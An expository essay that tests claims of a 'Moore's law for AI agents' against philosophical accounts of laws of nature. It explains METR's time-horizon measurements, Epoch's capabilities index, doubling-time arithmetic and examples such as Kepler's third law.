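# Whether a few independent measurements can establish a law, and how to assess claims that measures of AI progress converge

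## The claims at issue and how AI progress is measured

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by giving successive AI systems the same tests and plotting the results against the systems' release dates. Some of these plots are strikingly regular. Since early 2025, several people have called such a regularity a law, usually adding that more than one source shows it. Their claims raise two old questions of scientific method: how much evidence it takes to establish a law, and how much agreement between several measurements adds to that evidence.

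### Laws that people have declared

In the best-known case, METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, announced on 19 March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI agents could do was doubling about every seven months. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it work through a task on a computer step by step. METR called the trend "a kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI Digest titled its online explainer of the finding *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, leaving out the words "a kind of".

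"Ray's Law" followed on 28 April 2025, when the analyst Ray Wang wrote in Constellation Research's *Monday's Musings* (2025) that AI capabilities double every seven months. He presented this as the counterpart of Moore's law for intelligence and credited David Giambruno with codifying it. The article gives no data to support the seven-month figure and no unit for measuring capability.

In *Jolting Technologies*, the independent researcher David Orban (2025) proposed that AI capabilities grow faster than exponentially, so that their doubling time keeps shrinking. He tested his detection method on simulated data and wrote that empirical validation "awaits suitable longitudinal data". Within days METR published doubling-time estimates for nine other benchmarks, and Orban posted that his hypothesis was "confirmed in real-time" because the doubling time had dropped from seven months to four. The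 seven-month figure came from METR's software tasks, while the four-month figure was the median of the nine other benchmarks, whose doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. However, METR added that recent models also lay above the old trend on its own tasks.

These announcements combine two claims. One is that the regularity is a law, meaning that it holds under stated conditions and would still hold if other circumstances changed. A trend is only a direction or rate of change observed over a period, and it may stop when the conditions behind it change. A law's stated conditions are called its scope conditions, and they matter even in a paper's title. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the research behind METR's announcement, had been retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by the time a conference published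 it.

The other is a convergence claim: that several measurements or forecasts agree, and that their agreement is evidence that they are right. METR made a fairly modest one, reporting a similar trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair jobs from real software projects, and consistent results in a small experiment on its own code. Orban's was much stronger, since he took another group's numbers as proof of a hypothesis he had reached in a different way. A law and a convergence claim need separate arguments, because ten measurements could agree about a trend that ends next year, and the evidence for a genuine law could at first be a single good series.

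### Doubling times and straight lines

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) quotes METR co-founder Beth Barnes as saying that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line". The line is straight only on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor.

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double, and it stays the same however large the quantity gets. Suppose that agents can do ten-minute tasks today and that the length doubles every seven months:

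| Months from now | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length in minutes | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the length | 3.32 | 4.32 | 5.32 | 6.32 | 7.32 |

The minutes rise by 10, then 20, then 40, then 80, so on an ordinary plot they form a curve that keeps getting steeper. Their base-2 logarithm rises by exactly 1 each time, which makes a straight line. If L₀ is the starting length and T is the doubling time, then L(t) = L₀ · 2^(t/T), and taking logarithms gives log₂ L(t) = log₂ L₀ + t/T. The slope is 1/T, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

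An error that multiplies every length by the same factor does not change that slope. If every length in the table were ten times too large, the whole line would be 3.32 units too high but would rise at the same rate. AI would then reach any given length 3.32 doublings later than the plot suggests, a delay that METR put at about two years in its 2025 blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

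The same arithmetic applies to Ray's Law. A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles about 3.4 times in two years (24/7), growing roughly 10.8-fold, an increase of about 980%. Constellation Research gave 1500%, a sixteenfold rise, which would require four doublings in two years, or one every six months.

When growth is not exponential, the doubling time changes. Orban approximates it as ln 2 divided by the relative growth rate, which is the current speed of growth divided by the current level. If the relative rate rises, the doubling time shrinks and the line on the logarithmic plot bends upwards. Orban uses "jolt" to mean the third derivative of capability with respect to time, or the rate at which acceleration changes. Ordinary exponential growth also has a positive third derivative (for e^(kt) it is k³e^(kt)), so a positive jolt alone is not enough to distinguish his hypothesis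 from steady doubling. Orban grants that a positive jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times.

### How a time horizon comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually a percentage, which can't show which of two systems is better when both score near 0% or near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the first GPT model and its abler successor GPT-2 would both score zero on the hard mathematics of FrontierMath, while the much later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on the easy WinoGrande. To track progress over many years, researchers need a scale that covers a wider range of ability than a single benchmark does.

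METR measured tasks by how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. One task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and generally set a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. They had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. AI agents then made about eight attempts at each task. A program scored the attempts, and the researchers converted each score to success or failure.

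Agents mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and METR fits a smooth falling curve, a logistic curve, to each agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, has log-odds of about 1.39. The coefficient a is higher for more capable agents, and b describes how fast success falls with each doubling of task length. Logistic regression finds the values of a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable, with some adjustment to keep groups of near-identical tasks from counting too much.

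Take an imaginary agent with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6. The value of a is arbitrary, but 0.6 is close to the average slope on METR's tasks according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With human time in minutes, the formula gives:

| Human time | log₂ | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
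| 256 minutes | 8 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes | 10 | −2.4 | 8% |

The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It equals 2^(a/b), which here is 64 minutes. Setting the log-odds to 1.39 instead of 0 gives the 80% horizon, about 13 minutes. That is about a fifth as long, roughly the same gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons of real models. Both horizons are calculated from the same two coefficients. A better agent with a = 4.2 and the same slope would have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. Every further increase of 0.6 in a doubles the horizon again, so if a rises steadily, the plot shows the horizon in hours growing exponentially.

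A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. An agent's success rate varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR (2026) puts horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research work.

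The uncertainty around a single value can be very large. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The human times used as inputs are also uncertain, but the fit treats them as exactly known, as ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A suite with too few long tasks also cannot measure the horizons of the strongest agents. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new round adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to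 design new AI evaluations; METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI builds its long scale without timing anybody. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one score per AI model, by means of a formula that relates each model to each benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's steepness. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is the expected score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

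The steeper a benchmark's slope, the more sharply it separates models near its own level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Equal gains in percentage points can therefore reflect quite different gains in C.

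Epoch estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. In the first version, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale if other models were tested on both benchmarks. Every fit uses all the data, so new results can also shift the estimates for older models.

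The zero point and the unit are conventions. Adding ten to every C and every D leaves each predicted score unchanged. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a single value means nothing without others to compare it with.

ECI and METR's time horizons use formulas of the same form. Kwa and colleagues write their curve as σ(β(log h − log t)), where h is the agent's horizon and t is the human time for the task. Replacing log h with capability C and log t with difficulty D gives the form of Epoch's formula. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, whereas Epoch infers it from the AI models' scores. Because C corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, a steady rise in ECI points is consistent with an exponential rise in hours. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's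 horizon. Neither formula contains a release date, so any regular growth over time comes from the data.

### Measurements and forecasts

Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another team with the same access could check this by running the tasks again. Kwa and colleagues also fitted a line to past results and estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Their forecast that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031 required the further assumption that this trend would continue.

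The projected date depends on that premise. Going from the measured 59 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. Counting from early 2025, tasks would reach that length in the middle of 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the second half of 2027 if each takes four.

Measurements and predictions often appear on the same page. As of March 2026, AI Digest reported that agents could do coding tasks that take people more than fourteen hours. Further down, the same page gave eight hours as the seven-month trend's prediction for 2027. A reader who treated both figures as data would wrongly conclude that agents' performance was about to decline.

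A forecast can also depend on more than one extra premise. Ho and colleagues measured a rise of 0.55 units a year in the best models' capability, on the scale they used before the index took its present form. They extended the rise to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast assumes that the rise will continue and that the conversion, fitted to models with horizons of hours at most, will hold for horizons of months. METR's blog post included an explicit "if" in its extrapolation, while Constellation Research said its two-year increase will happen.

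## What separates a law from a trend or an accident

Anyone who extends a past regularity into the future needs a reason to expect it to continue. Calling it a law supplies such a reason only if laws differ from other true generalisations in a way that bears on cases nobody has observed yet. Philosophers often test ideas about that difference on a pair of statements:

- Every gold sphere measures less than a mile across.
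- Every uranium sphere measures less than a mile across.

No gold sphere is a mile wide, and no uranium sphere is a mile wide. Both statements are probably true everywhere and always, but the first looks like an accident. Nobody has built a gold sphere that large, and perhaps no planet holds enough gold for one, but nothing in physics forbids it. Physics does forbid the uranium sphere, because a uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Above a critical mass this chain reaction sustains itself, so the sphere would blow apart long before it was a mile wide. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen traces the pair of examples to Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), where his own version specifies enriched uranium.

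The two sentences have the same grammatical form and neither has an exception, so a law needs more than the right form and a perfect record. Universal scope does not distinguish laws either. The gold statement covers the whole universe without being a law, while Galileo's law of free fall, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, applies only on Earth. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* lists five conditions on which the main schools agree, including that a law holds at every time and place and that it contains no proper names. Galileo's law fails both.

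A more promising test is whether the generalization would still have held if circumstances had been different. Philosophers call claims about what would have happened counterfactuals. With enough gold, someone could have made a mile-wide gold sphere, but no one could have made a uranium one by collecting uranium. Karl Popper's example was the moa, an extinct bird of New Zealand. Suppose that the oldest moa ever to live died of an infection at twelve, and that a hunter had shot its healthy younger brother shortly before. "No moa lives beyond twelve" is then true of every moa in history, but it would have been false if the hunter had missed.

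### Lewis: laws as the best summary

The American philosopher David Lewis started from all the particular facts about the world. These facts can be organised into deductive systems, each made up of axioms and the theorems that follow from them. A system is stronger if it is more informative about the world, and simpler if its axioms are simpler. Dorst (2018), in *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, shows how strength and simplicity conflict with two extreme examples. A list of every particle's position and properties is very informative but hopelessly long, while "stuff happens" is short but almost uninformative. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities that belong to every true system with the best balance of simplicity and strength.

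This distinguishes the uranium statement from the gold one. The best system probably includes quantum theory, which together with the facts about uranium entails that no mile-wide uranium sphere exists. Nothing in the system entails the gold statement. Someone could add it as an axiom, but that would make the system more complicated and hardly more informative.

The account is attractive mainly because it explains laws as good summaries of the facts, with no hidden force or necessity behind them. It also fits scientific practice, from which Lewis took his standards of simplicity and strength. And it allows for laws that never apply exactly, such as Newton's law that a body free of all forces does not accelerate, though no such body exists.

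The main objection is that simplicity depends on human choices, starting with language. A statement that is short in one vocabulary may be long in another. Van Fraassen recalls that Henri Poincaré expected physicists to keep Euclidean geometry forever because it was the simplest, but that simplicity later counted against it once physicists had a richer geometrical language. Lewis replied that the basic terms must stand for natural classes, such as the stars, rather than arbitrary ones, such as people whose names begin with M. His account then needs a fact about which classes are natural, which is more than the plain summary it seemed to offer.

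Another objection is that Lewis's account might count some accidents as laws. The planets of the solar system orbit in nearly the same plane because of how the solar system began. Adding that fact to a system would make it more informative and only slightly less simple, so Lewis might have to count it as a law. A smooth exponential trend raises the same problem, because it is also a short statement that summarises a lot of data. Lewis could answer that a trend lasting a decade or two adds almost nothing to a summary of the whole history of the universe. That reply excludes most trends, but it would also exclude many useful regularities in biology and economics unless they follow from something more general.

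Dorst, who is sympathetic to Lewis, asks why anyone would care about discovering laws if they were only the most efficient summary. He proposes that laws are the principles of the system that is most useful for helping creatures like us make predictions.

### Armstrong: laws as necessary connections

David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, thought a law must be more than its instances. He described it as a relation between universals, which are properties that many things can share. If it is a law that all Fs are Gs, then being F necessitates being G, which he wrote as N(F,G). On this view, being uranium necessitates measuring less than a mile across, but being gold does not.

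His strongest argument is that "Every F is G" cannot explain why a particular F is G, because it already includes that case. Fred Dretske, who held a similar view, argued this too. But if a real connection between the two properties produces the pattern, that connection explains the past cases and gives a reason to expect the same in future ones. On Lewis's view, the law is partly made up of those future cases, so it is harder to see how it could be a reason to expect them.

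Another argument against Lewis uses an imaginary universe that contains only one particle, moving at a constant one metre per second. Newton's laws might hold there, in which case the particle's speed is an accident and a collision would have changed it. Or it might be a law that everything moves at that speed. If both are possible, then the facts about what happens do not settle what the laws are, and Lewis is wrong. Lewis's followers answer that these are two descriptions of one universe, not two possibilities.

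Van Fraassen's objection to Armstrong has two parts. The identification problem is to say which relation N is, and the inference problem is to show why N(F,G) guarantees that Fs are Gs. Calling the relation "necessitation" solves neither problem, and Lewis pointed out that the name can't give the relation the power to necessitate. Armstrong eventually answered that N is the causal relation, which holds between types of event as well as between single events, but his critics asked how one relation could hold between both.

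The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws, natural* (1998) raises the question of how anyone could tell which well-confirmed regularities reflect a necessity. The observations would look the same whether or not a necessity lay behind them. Armstrong's theory therefore describes what a law would be but provides no test for finding one.

### Van Fraassen: perhaps there are no laws

Van Fraassen concludes that no philosophical account of laws succeeds or can succeed. Solving either the identification problem or the inference problem tends to make the other harder. A philosopher who equates laws with necessary truths solves the inference problem, since whatever is necessary is true, but must then say what in the world makes them necessary. Treating necessity as a basic fact that needs no explanation avoids that question, but "necessary" is then only a label, and we can't infer from it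 that the law is true.

He also points out that scientists use the word haphazardly. They speak of Ohm's law but never of Schrödinger's law or Pauli's law, although Schrödinger's equation and Pauli's exclusion principle are far more important. The title "appears to be an honour", he writes, and it often persists for obscure historical reasons. We therefore can't tell what kind of regularity something is from the fact that it is called a law.

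Someone who agrees with him can still distinguish the two spheres, because accepted physical theory permits a universe with a mile-wide gold sphere but not one with a mile-wide uranium sphere. Making this distinction doesn't require believing in laws that exist independently of theories.

The usual objection to giving up laws is that we would have to give up much else too. Most people believe that a dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, and they ordinarily believe this because nature is regular in certain ways. Counterfactuals, causes and dispositions are as puzzling as laws, so it would be arbitrary to reject laws and keep the rest. Armstrong added that without laws nobody could have good reason to expect a regularity to continue. Van Fraassen does not accept that having a reason to believe something commits us to believing that there is a reason why it is so. A gambler who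 has watched a thousand spins can have good evidence that a roulette wheel favours red without any idea of what is wrong with the wheel.

### Woodward: what survives an intervention

Generalisations in sciences other than fundamental physics usually have exceptions and limited scope. James Woodward (2000) argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that such generalisations can still explain things if they are invariant, meaning that they would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes.

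The changes that matter when testing a generalisation's stability are changes to the things it is about, because even an accidental generalisation stays true under many unrelated changes. Woodward's example is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. This would still have been true if Mars had been elsewhere or China had had a different leader, but it would have been false if someone had put a penny in the pocket.

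To test whether X affects Y, Woodward imagines an intervention, an idealised experiment that changes X from outside. Any effect the intervention has on Y must come through X, and the intervention must not be correlated with other causes of Y. In a drug trial, giving patients the drug fails these conditions if the treated patients were healthier to begin with, or if knowing they received it makes them more hopeful and so helps them recover. The intervention need not be feasible or even involve people, because the test depends only on what would happen if it took place.

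A correlation can be good for prediction and still disappear when someone intervenes on one of the variables. Falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the reading is a good predictor of storms. If someone fixed the needle at random positions, storms would come and go as before, and the reading would no longer correlate with them. The gas law, PV = nRT, still holds under this kind of intervention. Here P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T absolute temperature. Heating a gas in a rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises T by 10%, and the pressure rises by 10% too. The law also gives the pressure at temperatures nobody tried, so we can use it to work out what would have happened under different conditions.

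The case for this approach is that it explains why experiments are so informative and why imperfect regularities can still be useful. A relationship may be invariant within one range and fail outside it. Invariance also comes in degrees, and Woodward wants to replace the all-or-nothing choice between law and accident with those degrees.

A drawback of Woodward's test is that some accepted laws fail it. The principle that nothing can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it rules out a change but does not relate a change in one quantity to a change in another, so there is nothing to intervene on. Woodward accepts this and concludes that such a law is not explanatory in his sense. The uranium statement has the same form, so the test does not directly distinguish it from the gold statement. It does distinguish the relationships behind them, because adding enriched uranium to a lump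 eventually sets off a chain reaction, whereas adding gold to a lump of gold only makes it bigger.

Woodward (2018) later gave a broader formulation in *Laws*, describing laws as generalisations that remain stable under various sorts of changes, or that are independent of background conditions in a certain way. The uranium statement counts as a law under this formulation because no rearrangement of the world's uranium would make it false, whereas a large enough supply of gold could make the gold statement false. This formulation is close to the view that a law is a regularity that holds under stated conditions and would still hold if other circumstances changed.

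Critics also suspect that Woodward's account is circular, because it defines causation in terms of interventions, which are themselves defined causally. He replies that judging whether X causes Y requires knowledge only of other causal relations, such as what changed X. That answers the objection, but it means that a researcher with no prior causal knowledge could not begin. The difficulty is greatest for historical processes, which nobody can reset and run again.

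### Goodman: which regularities to project

Nelson Goodman raised a problem that does not depend on what laws are. Any set of observations fits more than one regularity, and those regularities may give different predictions for the next case. To project a regularity is to extend it from the cases examined to the rest. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that not every regularity should be projected. In van Fraassen's version, a thing is grue if it is examined before the year 2000 and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before 2000 was both green and grue. People who projected "green" expected the emeralds first examined in 2001 to be green, but anyone who projected "grue" from the same evidence would have expected them to be blue.

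The same problem affects growth curves. Suppose a quantity measured every seven months, starting at month 0, is 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. One hypothesis is that it doubles every seven months. Another is that it does so until month 28 and then stays constant. Both fit all five measurements, but the first predicts 320 for month 35 and the second predicts 160. Plenty of real growth levels off, so we can't dismiss the second hypothesis just because it may look as contrived as "grue". Any reason to favour one over the other has to come from knowledge about the process that produced the numbers.

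Goodman thought that lawlikeness separates laws from accidents. A lawlike statement is one that would be a law if it were true, and he held that only lawlike statements gain support from their instances. Ten tosses of a fair coin seem to contradict him. The probability that all ten will land heads is 1 in 1,024 before the first toss and 1 in 2 after nine heads. Those nine heads have made the generalisation that all ten land heads far more probable, although it is not a law. Goodman's defenders point out that the nine heads only removed nine chances for the generalisation to fail, and the probability of heads on the tenth toss is still one half.

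Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter found an example that this defence does not cover. Of a hundred men in a room, the first fifty asked all say they are third sons. It is reasonable to become more confident that the next man is a third son too, perhaps because somebody invited only third sons, but nobody would take this pattern for a law. Elliott Sober and van Fraassen have both argued that what an instance supports depends on background beliefs. With suitable beliefs, almost any generalisation can gain support. A regularity can therefore be worth projecting without being a law, and successful predictions alone do not make it one.

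### Laws that hold "other things being equal"

Many regularities that scientists call laws have exceptions. When a metal bar is heated, its length increases by kL₀T, where k is a constant for the metal, L₀ the original length and T the rise in temperature, but the increase will be different if someone is hammering on both ends. Economists say that the price of a good rises when demand increases and supply stays fixed, but petrol prices have sometimes stayed the same in those circumstances because a government controlled them.

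The usual repair is to add a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause. Marc Lange and others worry that this makes the law untestable. If no one can list the things that must be equal, the law of the metal bar may mean only that the bar expands by kL₀T provided it expands by kL₀T. Any failure could then be explained by saying that other things were not equal, so no observation could count against the law.

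John Earman and John Roberts answer that the law for a heated bar's expansion needs only one condition, that no external stress acts on the bar. This version is testable, since an unstressed bar that expanded by the wrong amount would refute it. It works because physicists can describe the disturbance in the terms of physics. Jerry Fodor doubted that other sciences can always describe disturbances in their own terms. An economic regularity may break down because of a physical event, such as an earthquake, that economic vocabulary cannot describe.

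Nancy Cartwright raised the problem for fundamental physics. The law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as Gmm′/r², but if the bodies also carry electric charge, the actual force on them is different. Restricting the law to bodies affected by gravity alone makes it true, but then it hardly ever applies. Earman and Roberts read the law as describing only the gravitational part of the force, but Cartwright denies that a separate gravitational part exists.

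The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that context can limit what a generalisation covers without any hidden clause. In its example, an engineering professor says that a heated bar expands in proportion to its temperature. A student who objects that the bar might be hammered has probably not refuted him, because the professor was not talking about such cases. That is fair when everyone in the room knows which cases are meant. Context gives much less protection to a newly proposed law, because its supporters could decide after each failure that they had not been talking about that case. They can still be shown wrong if they write down beforehand which disturbances would excuse a failure.

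### Popper: why a trend is not a law

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* attacks the belief that history has laws of development that let us predict its course. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces the central passages, which argue roughly as follows.

The evolution of life, or of a human society, is a unique process. Many laws operate within it, including those of mechanics, chemistry and heredity, but a description of the whole process describes only one historical sequence. One observation may suggest a law, even the right one, but scientists must test a law on new instances, and a unique process offers none. Similarly, someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, cannot tell from that alone that it will become a butterfly.

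Popper then argues that explaining an event requires both universal laws and initial conditions. Suppose that a thread breaks when somebody hangs a two-pound weight on it. One such law is that any thread of this structure breaks under more than one pound. The initial conditions are that this is such a thread and that the weight on it was two pounds. The law alone does not imply that anything will break.

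A trend depends on initial conditions in the same way. If certain laws and conditions produce it, it will persist for as long as the conditions do. Marx described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, and Popper remarks that we should hardly expect it to continue in a population that was shrinking rapidly. People who overlook the conditions end up believing in what he calls "absolute trends", which don't depend on any conditions, and so they make unconditional prophecies rather than the conditional predictions of science. Popper's remedy is to try to imagine the circumstances in which the trend would disappear. He thought historicists could not do this, and called their failing "a poverty of imagination".

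A regularity can have a cause and still not be a law. In a variant of the gold spheres example, John Carroll suggests that there may be no gold sphere more than 1,000 miles across because the universe contains so little gold. The regularity would then be no coincidence, but it would depend on an initial condition, the amount of gold in the universe, and could have failed if there had been more.

Popper granted that explained trends exist, and the 1957 preface to his book, as the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes it, allows for predicting "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions". Suppose water runs at 12 litres a minute into an empty bath with straight sides and a base of 0.6 square metres, so that the level rises by 2 centimetres a minute. This trend follows from the flow of the tap, the area of the base and the law that water entering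 a vessel with no leak adds to the volume inside. Someone who knows all this can predict that the level will reach 20 centimetres after ten minutes if the tap stays as it is, that halving the flow will halve the rate, and that a bath 40 centimetres deep will overflow after twenty minutes at the original flow. Someone who had only plotted the level for the first ten minutes would have a straight line and could not tell from it that the rise would stop.

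Popper's critics have doubted that anyone held the views he attacked. *Historical Laws*, a review of his work, repeatedly asks who did and often finds no one. His uniqueness argument is easier to dispute, because a process that is unique as a whole may contain many repeated parts on which researchers can test laws. But even if Popper was wrong about both the history of ideas and uniqueness, a trend still lasts only as long as the conditions it depends on.

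### Four questions to ask of a regularity

The first question about a regularity is **what its scope conditions are**. For the bath, they include an open tap, a closed drain and water that is still below the rim. A regularity may be an absolute trend in Popper's sense if its supporters can't name any such conditions, and it may be empty if they keep adding conditions after each failure. Philosophers who want laws to be true everywhere and always would object to the question, because they don't count a regularity with local conditions as a law. Armstrong required laws to be universal, though he was willing to reconsider, and Lewis did not require this. Earman and Roberts would say that the laws of fundamental physics need no provisos. Woodward thinks a regularity of limited scope can still explain things, provided it is invariant within its range.

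**Does it support claims about what would have happened under other conditions?** The uranium statement supports the claim that every uranium sphere would still have been under a mile across if there had been more uranium, but the gold statement does not support the same claim about gold. Lewis and Armstrong would both expect a law to pass this test, although Lewis would think it passes because it is a law, not that passing helps make it one. Van Fraassen would reject the test because, in his view, such claims depend on assumptions that science alone does not supply. For example, "if someone had struck this match, it would have lit" is true only because the speaker silently assumes the match is dry, since it would not have lit if it were wet.

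A regularity may pass that test in one sense and still be useless for changing anything. If the barometer were falling, a storm would be on its way, but pushing the needle down does not bring one. Woodward's separate test is **whether the regularity survives intervention**. Lewis and Armstrong would not require a law to pass it, because neither defines laws in terms of intervention and the light-speed limit seems to be a law without passing. Van Fraassen could accept the experiment's result as a test of a theory while denying that it had revealed a law. When nobody can intervene, researchers must rely on natural changes that come close to an intervention, or on what they already know about the causes involved.

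The last question concerns that knowledge: **is there a mechanism**, meaning a set of parts and processes that produces the regularity? The chain reaction is the mechanism behind the uranium statement, and the gold statement has none. Neither Lewis nor Armstrong could require a mechanism for every law, because the most fundamental laws would have no deeper process to explain them. Woodward's definition does not mention mechanisms either, and people could use the relation between the pressure and volume of a gas before anyone had established what its molecules were doing. But the mechanism is often the only way to tell where a trend will end. In the bath example, someone who knows the flow of the tap and the height of the rim can work out when the bath will overflow, which they could not do from any number of further readings below the rim.

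## How much a few measurements can establish

Researchers often notice a regularity before they know the mechanism behind it, when they may have very few measurements. Gordon Moore had a handful of data points when he proposed his rule for computer chips, and Edwin Hubble had a couple of dozen galaxies when he proposed that more distant ones recede faster. Kepler's third law was based on six planets, and the Titius–Bode rule for the planets' distances was based on the same six. Balmer's formula for the light of hydrogen was based on four measurements. Physicists still use Kepler's law and Balmer's formula, but the Titius–Bode rule failed for Neptune. The number of data points can't explain the difference, since the Titius–Bode rule started with more than Balmer's formula did.

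### Fitting uses up data

A free parameter is a number in a formula that researchers adjust to make the formula fit the data. A straight line has two, its height and its slope, so it can pass exactly through any two points. Testing whether the data follow a straight line therefore requires at least three points.

Suppose that three measurements at equal intervals are 10, 20 and 40. A quantity that doubles every interval fits them exactly, and so does the parabola 10 + 5n + 5n², where n is the number of intervals since the first measurement. The next value is 80 if the quantity doubles and 70 if it follows the parabola, and at n = 7 the values are 1,280 and 290. The parabola has three free parameters, so it could have fitted any three measurements, and these do not test it. The exponential curve has only two, a starting value and a growth factor, so it could have missed the third measurement,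 and its fit counts as a single successful check.

Some choices make it easier to fit a curve to the data but don't appear in the curve's formula. A researcher chooses which kind of curve to try and which measurements to leave out, and may have tried a dozen other curves first. These choices are harder to count than parameters, and researchers often don't report them.

### Kepler's six planets

Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, states that the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to orbit the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. With the period P in years and the distance a in astronomical units (the Earth's distance is 1), P² = a³, or P = a^1.5. The table compares Kepler's figures with the periods the formula gives for his distances.

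| Planet | Distance | Period in days | Period from the formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.389 | 87.77 | 88.6 | +1.0% |
| Venus | 0.724 | 224.70 | 225.0 | +0.1% |
| Earth | 1 | 365.25 | 365.25 | 0 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 686.95 | 687.2 | +0.03% |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 4,332.62 | 4,331 | −0.04% |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 10,759.2 | 10,712 | −0.4% |

The formula has two adjustable numbers, the exponent and a constant that the choice of units sets to 1. That leaves four planets that could have failed to fit. The misfit could have been large, because the periods differ by a factor of more than 120. With an exponent of 1.4 instead of 1.5, Saturn's period would come out 21% too short, and even 1.45 would make it 11% too short. With 1.5, the errors are largest for Mercury and Saturn, and Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) gives reasons to expect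 poor data for both. Observations of Mercury depended on a correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere, and Saturn takes more than 29 years to complete an orbit.

Kepler had not predicted any of this. He had been looking for a relation between the planets' speeds and the sizes of their orbits since 1596, and had already tried one that did not match the known values. He also had little evidence from new cases. The law held for Jupiter's four known moons only to within about 30%, according to Tufts University. Kepler nevertheless called the relation "absolutely certain and exact", in the translation in the Bavarian Academy of Sciences' *The Planetary Laws*. His data supported only the weaker claim that the relation held to within about 1% for six planets and might well hold for a seventh.

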